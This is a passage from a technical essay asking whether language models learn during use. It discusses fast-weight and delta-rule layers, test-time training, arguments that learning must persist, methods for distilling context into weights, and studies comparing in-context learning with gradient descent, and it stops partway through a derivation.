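Statisticians call the last method nonparametric, because it keeps the data instead of summarising them in a fixed number of coefficients. If $s(k_i, q)$ measures how similar a key is to the query, the layer returns the single value *m* that best fits the stored values, with similar keys counting for more:

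$$y = \arg\min_m \sum_i s(k_i,q)\,\lVert v_i - m\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i s(k_i,q)\,v_i}{\sum_i s(k_i,q)}$$

If the values 3 and 5 are stored under identical keys, (3 − *m*)² + (5 − *m*)² is smallest at *m* = 4. Softmax attention matches this formula exactly if the model scales its keys and queries to the same length, as some models do.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the idea with layers that had no trained parameters. Each layer processed a sequence of 256 vectors and predicted each vector from the earlier ones. The rule behind the sequence changed after the first quarter. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were unlike the new ones and so received little weight. Ordinary least squares, which weighted every earlier pair equally, kept making large errors after the change. Linear attention did worst because it ignores correlations between the entries of the keys.

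A nearest-neighbour classifier, a standard nonparametric method, stores its examples unchanged and compares new cases with them, but textbooks class it as a learning method. McDermott and colleagues accordingly call softmax attention an online learner and the cached pairs its training set. In *Switching Linear Attention*, Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) write that the fitted function is "not learned during training; it is learned in-context".

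The cache can even take the place of weights in the formula for a neural network. Attention multiplies the query by a matrix of keys, applies the softmax and multiplies the result by a matrix of values. A two-layer network likewise multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. On this view, each new token adds one unit to the network's middle layer without changing the existing connections. That would satisfy Hull's definition of learning, which includes forming new connections as well as strengthening old ones.

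The difference between a list and a matrix is also a matter of degree. *Memory Caching* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a text into segments and stores a separate fast-weight memory for each one. The model then combines the outputs of these memories, and segments that resemble the current token count for more. This is an ordinary fast-weight layer when the whole text is one segment, and it comes close to standard attention when each token is its own segment. Anyone who counts the matrix as a set of weights but not the cache would have to say how many segments it takes before the memory no longer counts as weights.

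In practice, an engineer can delete a single token's entries from a cache but not from a matrix, where all the tokens overlap. For example, *TokenGate* (2026) describes a method that saves memory by removing less useful tokens partway through the network. In a 24-layer version of Qwen3.5, the method shortens the caches of the later attention layers, but the fast-weight layers before the removal point still use matrices built from the whole prompt.

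### How large the memory becomes

A cache can take up as much memory as the parameters. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each layer has eight key-value heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers in each vector. At 2 bytes per number, one token adds

$$32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the second is the number of bytes used to store each number. The parameters take up 16 gigabytes at the same precision, so the cache grows as large as the parameters after about 122,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. For OPT, the older model that Kwon and colleagues measured, this would take only about 32,000 tokens. Many newer models save memory by letting several queries share one set of keys and values.

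Measured in bytes, the cache can outgrow the frozen parameters. But bytes are a poor measure of what a model has learned, because the model can recompute the whole cache from the text, which takes up far less space. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, it takes 17 bits to identify each token, so all 122,000 tokens of the text would fit in about 260 kilobytes. The parameters, by comparison, were learned from trillions of words.

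A fast-weight matrix is small and doesn't grow with the text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the fast-weight layers in Qwen3.5 use 128-by-128 matrices, which hold 16,384 numbers each. A cached token's key and value, with 128 entries each, take up 256 numbers, so one matrix takes as much space as 64 cached tokens.

### Fast weights in current models

Delta-rule layers have moved from small experiments into widely available models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates one of these, Qwen3.5, to February 2026. It is an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), and the largest version in Raschka's comparison has 397 billion parameters and 60 layers. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of the delta rule, and the rest use softmax attention. Two related models, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-Coder-Next, have the same mixture.

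Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate, a number $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole matrix before each update:

$$W_t = \lambda_t W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \lambda_t W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

If $\lambda_t$ were always 0.99, a value that no later token changed would fade to about 37% of its strength after 100 tokens. In practice, the slow weights compute the gate from each token, so the model can keep the matrix almost intact during one passage and clear it quickly at the start of another. Wang and colleagues show that, in regression terms, the gate works like a penalty on large weights, which engineers also use when training slow weights.

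Other developers have adopted variants. Kimi Linear has 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, which belongs to the same family, and seven attention layers of another kind. Raschka (2026) notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that a more recent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, also combines Kimi Delta Attention with other attention layers. Researchers are still changing the update rule. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing old values from writing new ones, and includes tests with models of 31.6 billion parameters.

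The trend is far from universal. *Qwen3.5*, an article subtitled "Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore", points out that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 compress the cache instead of replacing it. Developers who use delta-rule layers also keep some full attention because, as Raschka explains, a fixed-size matrix has to compress the past, while full attention can look up earlier tokens directly.

These hybrid models therefore form two kinds of memory in one session. When a user corrects an earlier statement, the delta-rule layers may overwrite part of what they had stored, while the attention layers keep both versions. The parameter file stays the same, so the models are frozen in the usual sense, even though most of their layers contain a matrix that changes by gradient steps.

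### Training some of the parameters during use

Test-time training goes further and takes explicit gradient steps on some of a model's parameters while it is in use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, tested a version in which the model trains on the text it is reading. It takes an ordinary training step on some of its weights after every batch of *b* tokens:

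$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the usual loss for predicting token *t*, η is the step size, and *b* is about 1,000 in the main experiments. This loss directly measures how well the model predicts the text, unlike the error in a delta-rule layer. When generating text, the model also trains on its own output once it has produced enough to fill a batch.

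Only the feed-forward parts in the last quarter of the layers change. The other parameters stay fixed, including those used for attention, because changing them made training unstable. Each layer that changes also has a second, fixed feed-forward part to protect what the model learned before. The attention layers can look back only about 8,000 tokens, so any information kept from earlier tokens must be stored in the changing weights.

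An ordinary model gains little from such updates because its training didn't prepare it for them. Tandon and colleagues showed this with a toy model that had no attention and therefore no memory of earlier tokens. When the model was trained in the ordinary way, updating its weights as it processed text improved its predictions only slightly. They trained another version by letting it take the update steps on each training text, measuring its loss along the way, and adjusting the starting weights $W_0$ to reduce that loss. This version predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention. Its training had prepared it to learn during use, much as the outer loop prepares a model for the inner loop in the GPT-3 paper.

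The main experiments used models with 3 billion parameters and texts of up to about 128,000 tokens. At every length, the method predicted the text of books slightly better than full attention did, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. Models that combined short-range attention with Gated DeltaNet or a similar design fell behind as the texts got longer. The method needed enough changeable memory to keep up with full attention on long texts. In a smaller model with 24 layers, updating three layers was not enough, updating six was, and updating 12 hardly helped further. The main drawback was training, which took 3.4 times as long as for an ordinary transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens.

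The method did very badly at recalling details. In three tests, the researchers hid a short string in about 128,000 tokens of irrelevant text and asked the model for it.

| Hidden string | Full attention | Test-time training | Gated DeltaNet with short-range attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass-key | 99% | 6% | 7% |
| A number | 86% | 5% | 5% |
| A long random identifier | 64% | 3% | 3% |

The attention window covers about 6% of such a text, so the model probably found the string only when it happened to be near the end. In shorter texts, the success rate for pass-keys was also close to the share of the text that the window covered. The changing weights evidently improved predictions without storing this kind of detail. Tandon and colleagues expected this, and compare the model to a student who has forgotten the first word of a lecture but still benefits from its ideas. Full attention succeeded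 in these tests, which shows that a cache is excellent at keeping details, but whether that matters for learning depends on how learning is defined.

A model that uses this method is not frozen, since some of its original parameters change as it reads. But in the experiments the model started each new text from $W_0$, and $W_0$ and the text together determined all the later weights, just as the parameters and the text determine a cache. An operator who checked only the file on disk could not tell such a model from a frozen one. Tandon and colleagues point out that the method also counts as a recurrent network whose memory consists of the weights of its feed-forward parts. They derive it in a few steps from earlier methods that learn to predict values from keys, including the delta rule and Nested Learning.

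### Would every program with memory have changing weights?

One could object that this use of "weights" is too broad. A word processor changes numbers in memory with every keystroke, and nobody would say its weights are changing. If any stored number can be a weight, the claim that a model's weights change during a session means only that the model has a memory.

The mathematics partly supports the objection. Irie and Gershman note that writing the entries of a fast-weight matrix as one long vector would make it look like the memory of an ordinary recurrent network. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts suggested that loops in a network can imitate changing connections. Cotter and Conwell's proof that fixed-weight networks can learn uses the same idea by turning one network's weights into another's activations.

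Defenders of the fast-weight view can reply that a weight is defined by its function, which is to multiply an incoming signal and so help determine how the network turns later inputs into outputs. The letters in a document don't do this to the next letter someone types. On this view, it also doesn't matter whether a programmer arranges the stored numbers as a matrix or a vector, because the network still multiplies them by the query to get its answer.

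That reply excludes the word processor, but not a spreadsheet that converts currencies. When a user types in a new exchange rate, the spreadsheet stores it and multiplies every later amount by it. A second condition, that the stored numbers change in a way that reduces an error, excludes the spreadsheet. A delta-rule layer meets this condition because it changes its stored numbers in proportion to the error in what they recall, which makes that error smaller. The spreadsheet stores whatever the user types without computing an error.

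The second condition is necessary for another reason. Tandon and colleagues remark that any network with a gating mechanism can count as a fast weight programmer. In many current transformers, one half of a feed-forward layer computes numbers that multiply the output of the other half. These numbers act as weights for a moment, but the layer discards them before the next token, so it retains nothing from the current token and has not learned from it.

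Fast weights therefore count as learning only if they also carry information from earlier text to later text and, on a stricter standard, reduce an error. Delta-rule layers meet both conditions. A softmax cache meets the first, but the model never corrects its entries, so on the stricter standard the correction would have to happen in the layers that read the cache.

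## The view that learning must outlast the context

A model's cache and fast-weight matrices normally disappear when a session ends, and some researchers think this is enough to rule out learning. On their view, a model that keeps no trace of two French word pairs in its next session only adapted to them temporarily, much as eyes adapt to a dark room.

### The case for permanence

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use, a huge bottleneck for AI. Patel's practical complaint was that a person gets better at a job over time, but a language model starts every session with the abilities it had on release.

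Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), went further in September 2025, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. Sutton conceded that a model can answer if asked what a user will say next. But he said that if the user then says something else, the model is not surprised and does not change: "To learn that, they'd have to make an adjustment." Patel replied that models do adjust in context, since a model working on a maths problem may find that its approach is wrong and start again with another. Sutton was not persuaded, and when Patel later described the context a new employee picks up about clients and the company, he answered that in a continual learner this "just goes into the weights".

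Sutton's reason was the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so the agent has to learn the habits of its own clients as it meets them. Sutton and Khurram Javed have since founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

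The claim that a model does not change when something unexpected happens is true of the parameter file but not of the running model. Sutton cares about the file because the next conversation starts from it. The big world hypothesis is a good argument that an agent must store a great deal during use, but a weaker argument that it must store this information in weights.

### The comparison with amnesia

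In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past and the last few moments but cannot form new long-term memories. Similarly, a deployed model can use the information in its context and what it stored during training, mainly in its feed-forward layers, but nothing passes from the context to those layers.

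The best-known patient with amnesia, Henry Molaison, had an operation for epilepsy in 1953 that removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he could hold the number 584 in mind for about 15 minutes by working out ways to remember it. A minute or so after turning to something else, he had forgotten both the number and the methods. People with amnesia can therefore take in new information and use it within a conversation. Psychologists usually attribute this to short-term memory and still describe such patients as unable to learn new facts, which fits the permanence view.

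But Molaison did learn some things that lasted. Milner had him trace a star while he could see the star and his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he became fast and accurate, although he did not remember practising. A frozen model has no equivalent of this, because its parameters are the same after a thousand practice sessions as they were before. If anything, the comparison with amnesia overstates what the model retains.

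In other ways the comparison understates what the model can retain. Molaison had to keep rehearsing three digits to remember them, whereas a context can hold a long novel, and a change of subject doesn't erase it. A user can also reload a saved transcript and carry on, but nobody could restore Molaison's memory of an afternoon he had forgotten. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* instead uses the comparison of Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. That fits a model whose software saves notes between sessions, because the model has to reread the notes each time.

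### Knowledge that builds on itself

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes requires more than permanence for "real" continual learning. The main examples are the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Both have rules for permanently changing their adjustable parameters so that later actions or predictions improve. Both can also start from almost nothing and keep building on what they have learned, without an expert to copy. Byrnes argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert.

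By this standard, much of what looks like learning within a session does not count. A commenter pointed out that models now do eight-hour programming jobs, which involve getting to know an unfamiliar code base. Byrnes replied that this would be learning for a human but not for a model trained on billions of lines of code, which can recombine what it learned in training. Another commenter described an agent that records a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up months later. Byrnes did not accept this as real continual learning either, even though the record is permanent, because looking up facts does not enable a system to understand things it could not understand before.

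Byrnes supports the claim with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) from a model's training data and then put textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A reader has to understand the concepts in order, because eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without knowing what a matrix is. At each new token, a transformer has only as many steps for this as it has layers, because information cannot pass from a later layer back to an earlier one. A student who spends weeks on the books can come to understand pages that were gibberish at first because her brain changes as she studies, but according to Byrnes those pages stay gibberish to the frozen model.

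One commenter replied that information gets from the last layer back to the first whenever the model writes something. The model can put a conclusion into words, and its early layers can then process those words and store a useful representation of the new concept in the cache. The cache would then serve the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answered that the model's notes only add more textbook for it to understand within the same number of layers. The commenter granted that current models were bad at this, but thought reinforcement learning might teach them to write explanations that suit their own early layers.

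Byrnes wrote in March 2026 that nobody had run the experiment. The premise about layers is correct for a standard transformer. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, for example, each layer takes one gradient step. How far written notes make up for the limit is an empirical question. Another commenter attributed the limit to the design of the standard transformer and suggested that a model with the right kind of recurrent memory might learn over long periods. Byrnes's argument is about what a model can learn from its context, not how long the learning lasts, because if Byrnes is right, a frozen transformer would fail at linear algebra even in a session that never ended.

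### Permanence as a matter of degree

On a computer, how long a change lasts depends mostly on what the operator saves. A cache saved to disk lasts as long as a parameter file. Test-time training changes some weights during use, but Tandon and colleagues reset them for each new text. Requiring that learning last is therefore different from requiring that weights change.

*RoDeL* (2026) studies a method that falls between a saved cache and a retrained model. For each document, the system trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and attaches it to a frozen model to answer questions about that document. The adapter persists after the document has left the context, but like a saved cache, it affects the model only while attached.

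A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed defining continual learning as an irreversible update. That would exclude nearly all software, because an engineer can usually restore an old copy of the parameters. A more promising defence is that people keep a skill without anyone deciding to save it, whereas a model keeps nothing from a session unless other software stores it and loads it again. Today's chatbots do differ from people in this way, but a company could reduce the difference by changing how it runs the model. Another commenter suggested counting a succession of models as the learner, since developers use reactions to one version when they build the next. That learner does retain something from its conversations, but only from one release to the next.

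### Ordering the parts of a model by how often they change

*Nested Learning* replaces the division between short-term and long-term memory with a scale of update frequency. A component's frequency is the number of times it updates in the time the slowest component takes to update once. If slow weights update once per text and fast weights update at every token, the fast weights have a frequency of 1,000 for a 1,000-token text.

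A standard transformer has components only at the two ends of this scale. Attention, which computes a new output for every token, has an infinite frequency, and the feed-forward layers of a frozen model have a frequency of zero. Behrouz and colleagues add frequencies in between with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. If one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, a session of 50,000 tokens changes the first 50 times and the second five times, so the first adapts faster and the second keeps what it has stored for longer.

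A follow-up paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), concludes that "the fragility and/or stability of memories are relative". A block is long-term memory compared with the faster block before it and short-term memory compared with the slower one after it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks learning must last for a fixed minimum time. It gives less support to the claim that a frozen transformer learns, because such a model has no components that update at intermediate frequencies. The scale may be continuous, but everything the model picks up in a session is at the short-term end.

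*Nested Learning* also argues that pretraining is a form of in-context learning, in which the context is the entire training corpus and the model's layers compress it into their parameters. On this view, a model's very long first context has ended by the time it is released, and each session gives it a short new one.

The description undermines the idea that training and prompting are different in kind, but it stretches the word "context". A model can look up the exact wording of its prompt through the cache, whereas it retains only the effect of its training texts on its parameters. Each session could just as easily be called a short training run. Behrouz and colleagues also do not treat training and prompting as equally good. They accept that in-context learning adapts a model to new tasks, but they compare the model to an amnesiac because it cannot keep the result.

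### Distilling a context into parameters

If the only problem with in-context learning is that it doesn't last, engineers can try to make it last. Researchers call this consolidation, after the process by which the brain turns recent experiences into stable memories. The usual method is context distillation. Engineers give a model, called the teacher, a document in its context, then train a copy, called the student, to give nearly the same answers without the document.

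Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, measure how well consolidation works by comparing scores on the same questions without the context, with it, and without it again after consolidation.

$$\text{consolidation rate} = \frac{\text{score after consolidation} - \text{score without context}}{\text{score with context} - \text{score without context}}$$

If a model scores 20% without a manual, 90% with it, and 76% after consolidation, the rate is 56/70, or 80%. A second measure, the retention rate, is the share of the original score that the model keeps on questions the context should not affect.

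In Cortex, the model first reads the context and writes questions that the context might help answer. It then answers them with the context in view. The student is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities along those answers and the vectors inside the teacher's layers. Training changes only the parameters newly added to the feed-forward layers.

In one test, the researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter model 50 factual corrections one after another. Cortex recovered 88.9% of the improvement the corrections produced in context, and the model kept 99.8% of its other performance. With AlphaEdit, a method designed for editing facts, the figures were about 23% and 96%.

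What gets lost depends partly on the practice questions, since training covers only the uses of the context that appear in them. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for its model Claude, which has to select what is worth remembering before it is clear what comes next. A cache keeps everything, so that selection can wait until a later query arrives.

### Exact and approximate conversion

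For linear attention, it is possible to convert a prompt without any training or loss. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, show that changing the existing weights is not enough, but that adding new terms is. The reason becomes clear if the sum that makes up linear attention is split into a part for the prompt and a part for the text after it:

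$$y_t = \Big(\underbrace{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{prompt}} v_i k_i^{\top}}_{B} \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{later text}} v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q_t$$

The matrix *B* depends only on the prompt. If all the vectors in the later text doubled, their part of the output would grow eightfold, because the key, value and query would each double. The prompt's part would only double, because the query would double while *B* stayed the same. New values for $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_Q$ can't reproduce both kinds of growth, so *B* has to be an extra term, which Chen and colleagues call a bias. The fast-weight matrix then starts from *B* instead of zero.

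With softmax attention, each token's share depends on the scores of all the others, so the prompt's contribution does not reduce to a fixed matrix. A prompt has the same effect as a change of weights, but the change is different for every token. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) therefore approximate the prompt's effect with a single change that fits all the tokens as well as possible. To find it, they run the model on the same examples with and without the prompt and compare the attention outputs at each layer. One part of the single change is the average of the changes for each token. If the changes for three tokens were 2, 3 and 7, the single change would be 4.

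They tried this on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters.

| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy after conversion, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up an invented dictionary of 8 entries | 100% | 99% |
| Looking up an invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

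The invented entries mostly survived the conversion, although they were new to the model. But accuracy on capitals fell by more than 30 points, even though the prompt only had to elicit something the model already knew. Accuracy on the dictionaries also dropped considerably when Mazzawi and colleagues worded the questions differently from those used in the conversion. The new weights evidently stored the entries in a form tied to the original wording of the questions.

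### Google's sleep framework

Google Research's October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*, presents consolidation as a regular phase of a model's operation. The method, from *Language Models Need Sleep*, builds on the chain of blocks that update at different frequencies. Just before a fast block updates and loses some of what it holds, the system adds a few new parameters to the next slower block and trains only these until the model with the new parameters behaves like the model before the update. The fast block can then start afresh. In a second stage, which the paper calls dreaming, the model writes its own practice texts and trains on the most useful ones.

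Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about Wikipedia passages after the passages had left its context.

| Method | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep framework without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data | 46.7% | 43.2% |
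| Full sleep framework | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Even the best method answered fewer than half the questions. The answers are phrases from the passages, so a model with the right passage in its context could copy them. Most of the improvement came from dreaming, which suggests that a model retains a text better if it practises using it.

The framework did better at keeping one skill while learning another. The researchers had models learn to translate from two languages absent from their training, Manchu and Kalamang. A model that relied on its context alone did well with either language, but lost most of its improvement when it learned them one after the other. With three consolidation stages, a model came close to the scores it had reached on each language separately. However, each sleep adds parameters to some layers.

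### Does conversion show that something was already learned?

In most of these methods, the student's new ability comes from a teacher that has only its old parameters and the context. In Cortex, the model even writes most of the practice questions and answers itself. If the student counts as having learned the 50 corrections, it seems arbitrary to say that the teacher had learned nothing from them. The argument is strongest for linear attention, where conversion only moves the matrix *B* from temporary to permanent storage, and it is hard to see how copying numbers could produce learning that had not already happened.

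The teacher in distillation is a model that has read the text, so it differs from a textbook, which also passes on knowledge but hasn't learned anything. Reading the text doesn't always help a model. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a memory failure, in which a model can use information while it is in context but loses the benefit afterwards, from a capability failure, in which it does badly even with the information in view. Consolidation is for memory failures, so it presupposes that the model can already use the context, which a textbook cannot do.

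A more serious difficulty is that conversion works just as well when the context taught the model very little. In the experiment with Gemma, conversion preserved the effect of the instruction to add numbers perfectly, presumably because the model could already add and needed only the instruction to do so. Successful conversion shows that weights can reproduce the context's effect on the model's behaviour, but not whether the context supplied a new skill or selected an existing one.

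Changing a model's parameters can also enable it to solve puzzles that it failed to solve with examples in context. Behrouz and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model puzzles from ARC, a test that requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. With the examples in context, the model solved none of the eight test puzzles. With the sleep framework, its success rate was 80%. The comparison is not quite even, because the model had first practised writing useful training data on 11 other puzzles, and the researchers had left out puzzles that standard methods could not solve. Still, the improvement can't have been a copy of what the model did in context, because it had solved none of the puzzles that way.

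## Do models trained on text perform optimisation steps when they read examples?

Transformers trained only on regression problems can learn to take gradient steps in the forward pass. Language models train on ordinary text, so they may have learned to do something else. The claim that they also perform gradient descent when they read examples can mean at least three things. It may mean only that a model's answers match those of a copy fine-tuned on the same examples. It may mean that the model's layers compute errors and correct them. Or it may mean both that the layers do this and that training produced the computation because it lowers the loss on some task.

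Matching outputs, findings about a model's internal circuits and findings about its training support different claims. By analogy, two calculators can both show 56 for 7 × 8, although one adds up eight sevens and the other looks up the answer in a table. Someone would have to open a calculator to learn which method it uses, and even then would not know why its designer chose that method.

### Implicit fine-tuning in GPT models

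Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that GPT models implicitly fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. They started from the resemblance between linear attention and a layer that gradient descent has changed:

$$\underbrace{\Big(W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q}_{\text{linear attention}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^{\top}\Big)\,x}_{\text{layer after gradient steps}}$$

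The sum on the left is over the example tokens, and $W_0$ there is the contribution of attention to the rest of the prompt. On the right, $W_0$ is the layer's original weights, and each $e_i$ is an error signal multiplied by the step size. Both sums consist of outer products, so Dai and colleagues called the value vectors "meta-gradients".

The two formulas have the same form, but that doesn't make a value vector an error. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, value vectors equal errors only because the researchers chose the value matrix to make them equal, and this derivation doesn't show that a GPT model has such a matrix. The derivation also leaves out the softmax, an omission that Dai and colleagues list as a limitation.

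They therefore also ran experiments on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six datasets that required classifying texts, for example by sentiment or news topic. Each model answered with up to 32 examples in its prompt. They then trained a copy of the model on the same examples in the same order, with one gradient step per example, and tested it without the examples in its prompt. To keep the comparison close, they updated only the matrices that produce keys and values.

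The table gives averages over the six datasets. Cosine similarity is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles.

| What they compared | Baseline | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the mistakes corrected by fine-tuning that the examples in context also corrected | None | 86% | 89% |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | About 0, for random changes | 0.186 | 0.225 |
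| Cosine similarity of attention scores within the question | 0.338 and 0.355, before fine-tuning | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | About 0, for random scores | 0.193 | 0.214 |

Much of the overlap in corrected mistakes would be expected by chance. On SST2, a dataset of film reviews, the smaller model got 29.5% of the answers wrong without examples and 7.3% wrong with them, so the examples must have corrected at least three quarters of its mistakes. If fine-tuning had corrected mistakes independently of the examples, the expected overlap would still have been at least 75%, compared with the 92% that Dai and colleagues found.

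Reading the examples in context also raised the smaller model's accuracy considerably more than fine-tuning did, so if it was a kind of fine-tuning, it was more effective than the kind tested. Averaged over the six datasets, the model's accuracy was 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in context.

Dai and colleagues also tried to use the analogy to improve attention. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, so they added a running average of past values to the attention output. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six in-context learning tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also gives recent tokens more influence, which was already known to help language models. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that attention performs gradient descent.

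### Similarity without training

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a problem in how Dai and colleagues measured changes in attention output. The original measure scaled each output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

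Suppose the output without examples is (1, 0, 0). Examples in context add (0, 1.73, 0) to it, and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 1.73). These changes are at right angles, so their similarity should be 0. The new outputs both have length 2, and scaling them to length 1 gives (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). Subtracting (1, 0, 0) leaves (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0.87), whose similarity is 0.25. The shared −0.5 comes entirely from the scaling, and the resulting score is higher than either average in the table. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average for the real model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

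They then ran the same test on a network with random weights. Across five datasets, the similarity between its changes in attention output and those from fine-tuning averaged about 0.09, the same as for the trained model. A network with random weights can't learn from examples in its prompt, so a similarity of this size isn't evidence that training gave the model a learning procedure. On a corrected measure of changes in attention scores, however, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15.

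The model's structure also gives reason to doubt that reading examples amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. Fine-tuning computes an error at the output and passes it backwards, so the change to an early layer depends on all the layers above it. But when a model reads a prompt, the output of an early layer depends only on the layers below it. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint "layer causality".

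They tried a form of fine-tuning that obeys the constraint, in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and updates only its own weights. Averaged over all six datasets, similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention scores, which is still low. The similarity between the updates from the two kinds of fine-tuning was also low, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

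These results count against the claim that a model imitates fine-tuning of its own weights. A language model could still fit a small function such as a line, as the regression networks did, without imitating a change to its billions of parameters. Deutch and colleagues note that people use "gradient descent" for both processes, and that their measures test only whether every layer imitates its own fine-tuning.

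### Tests on LLaMA-7B

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a larger model trained on natural text. One of their arguments is that the two can't be equivalent because they respond differently to the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples before it takes a step, so their order has no effect, but language models often change their answers when the examples in a prompt are rearranged.

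Deutch and colleagues replied that this rules out only gradient descent on all the examples at once. Dai and colleagues had taken one step per example, which makes the result depend on the order. But Shen and colleagues had also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two common variants in which the order can matter. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news dataset in ten orders and measured how much the probabilities of its answers varied. The order still mattered considerably more in context than with either variant.

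Their main experiments used four datasets and one, two, four or eight examples. They fine-tuned the model for 200 passes over the examples, sometimes changing all the weights and sometimes only the value matrix of a single layer, which earlier work suggested might contain a smaller learner. They compared the ten most probable next tokens after fine-tuning with the top ten when the examples were in the prompt. The two lists overlapped much less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Accuracy was usually higher with the examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

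The low overlap is hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned at different step sizes and for different lengths of time, and most of those pairs had little overlap too. Gradient descent can change a model in many ways, so a mismatch with a few of them doesn't rule out the rest. Fine-tuning for 200 passes is also very different from the single pass Dai and colleagues used.

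Fine-tuning used the examples inefficiently. With eight examples, the fine-tuned model got 42% of the news questions and 49% of the film reviews right. It took 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%. Shen and colleagues describe these results as comparable to what the model achieved with far fewer examples in context. They suggest that examples in context help the model recognise a task it already knows a good deal about.

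They also doubted that real models contain anything like von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This objection is weaker than the experiments, because matrices with very different entries can perform the same computation. For example, rotating all the model's vectors and matrices together would remove the zeros without changing the result.

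*IA2* (2025) found a similar result in later models. It compared activations in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 100 test questions from each of several datasets. When the models had examples in the prompt, their activations did not align with those of copies trained on the same examples. A model that reads examples therefore does not generally end up in the same state as one fine-tuned on them, at least with the usual fine-tuning methods.

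### A prompt as a change of weights

Another approach is to start from the effect of the context and work out which weight change would reproduce it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved in *Learning without training* (2025, revised June 2026) that such a change exists for any context, with or without the softmax.

They considered a block made up of an attention layer and a feed-forward part, which begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix *W*. For a given token, let *a* be the output of attention without the context and $a_C$ the output with it. The feed-forward part normally receives $a_C$. If it received *a* instead, a suitable change to *W* could make up for the difference:

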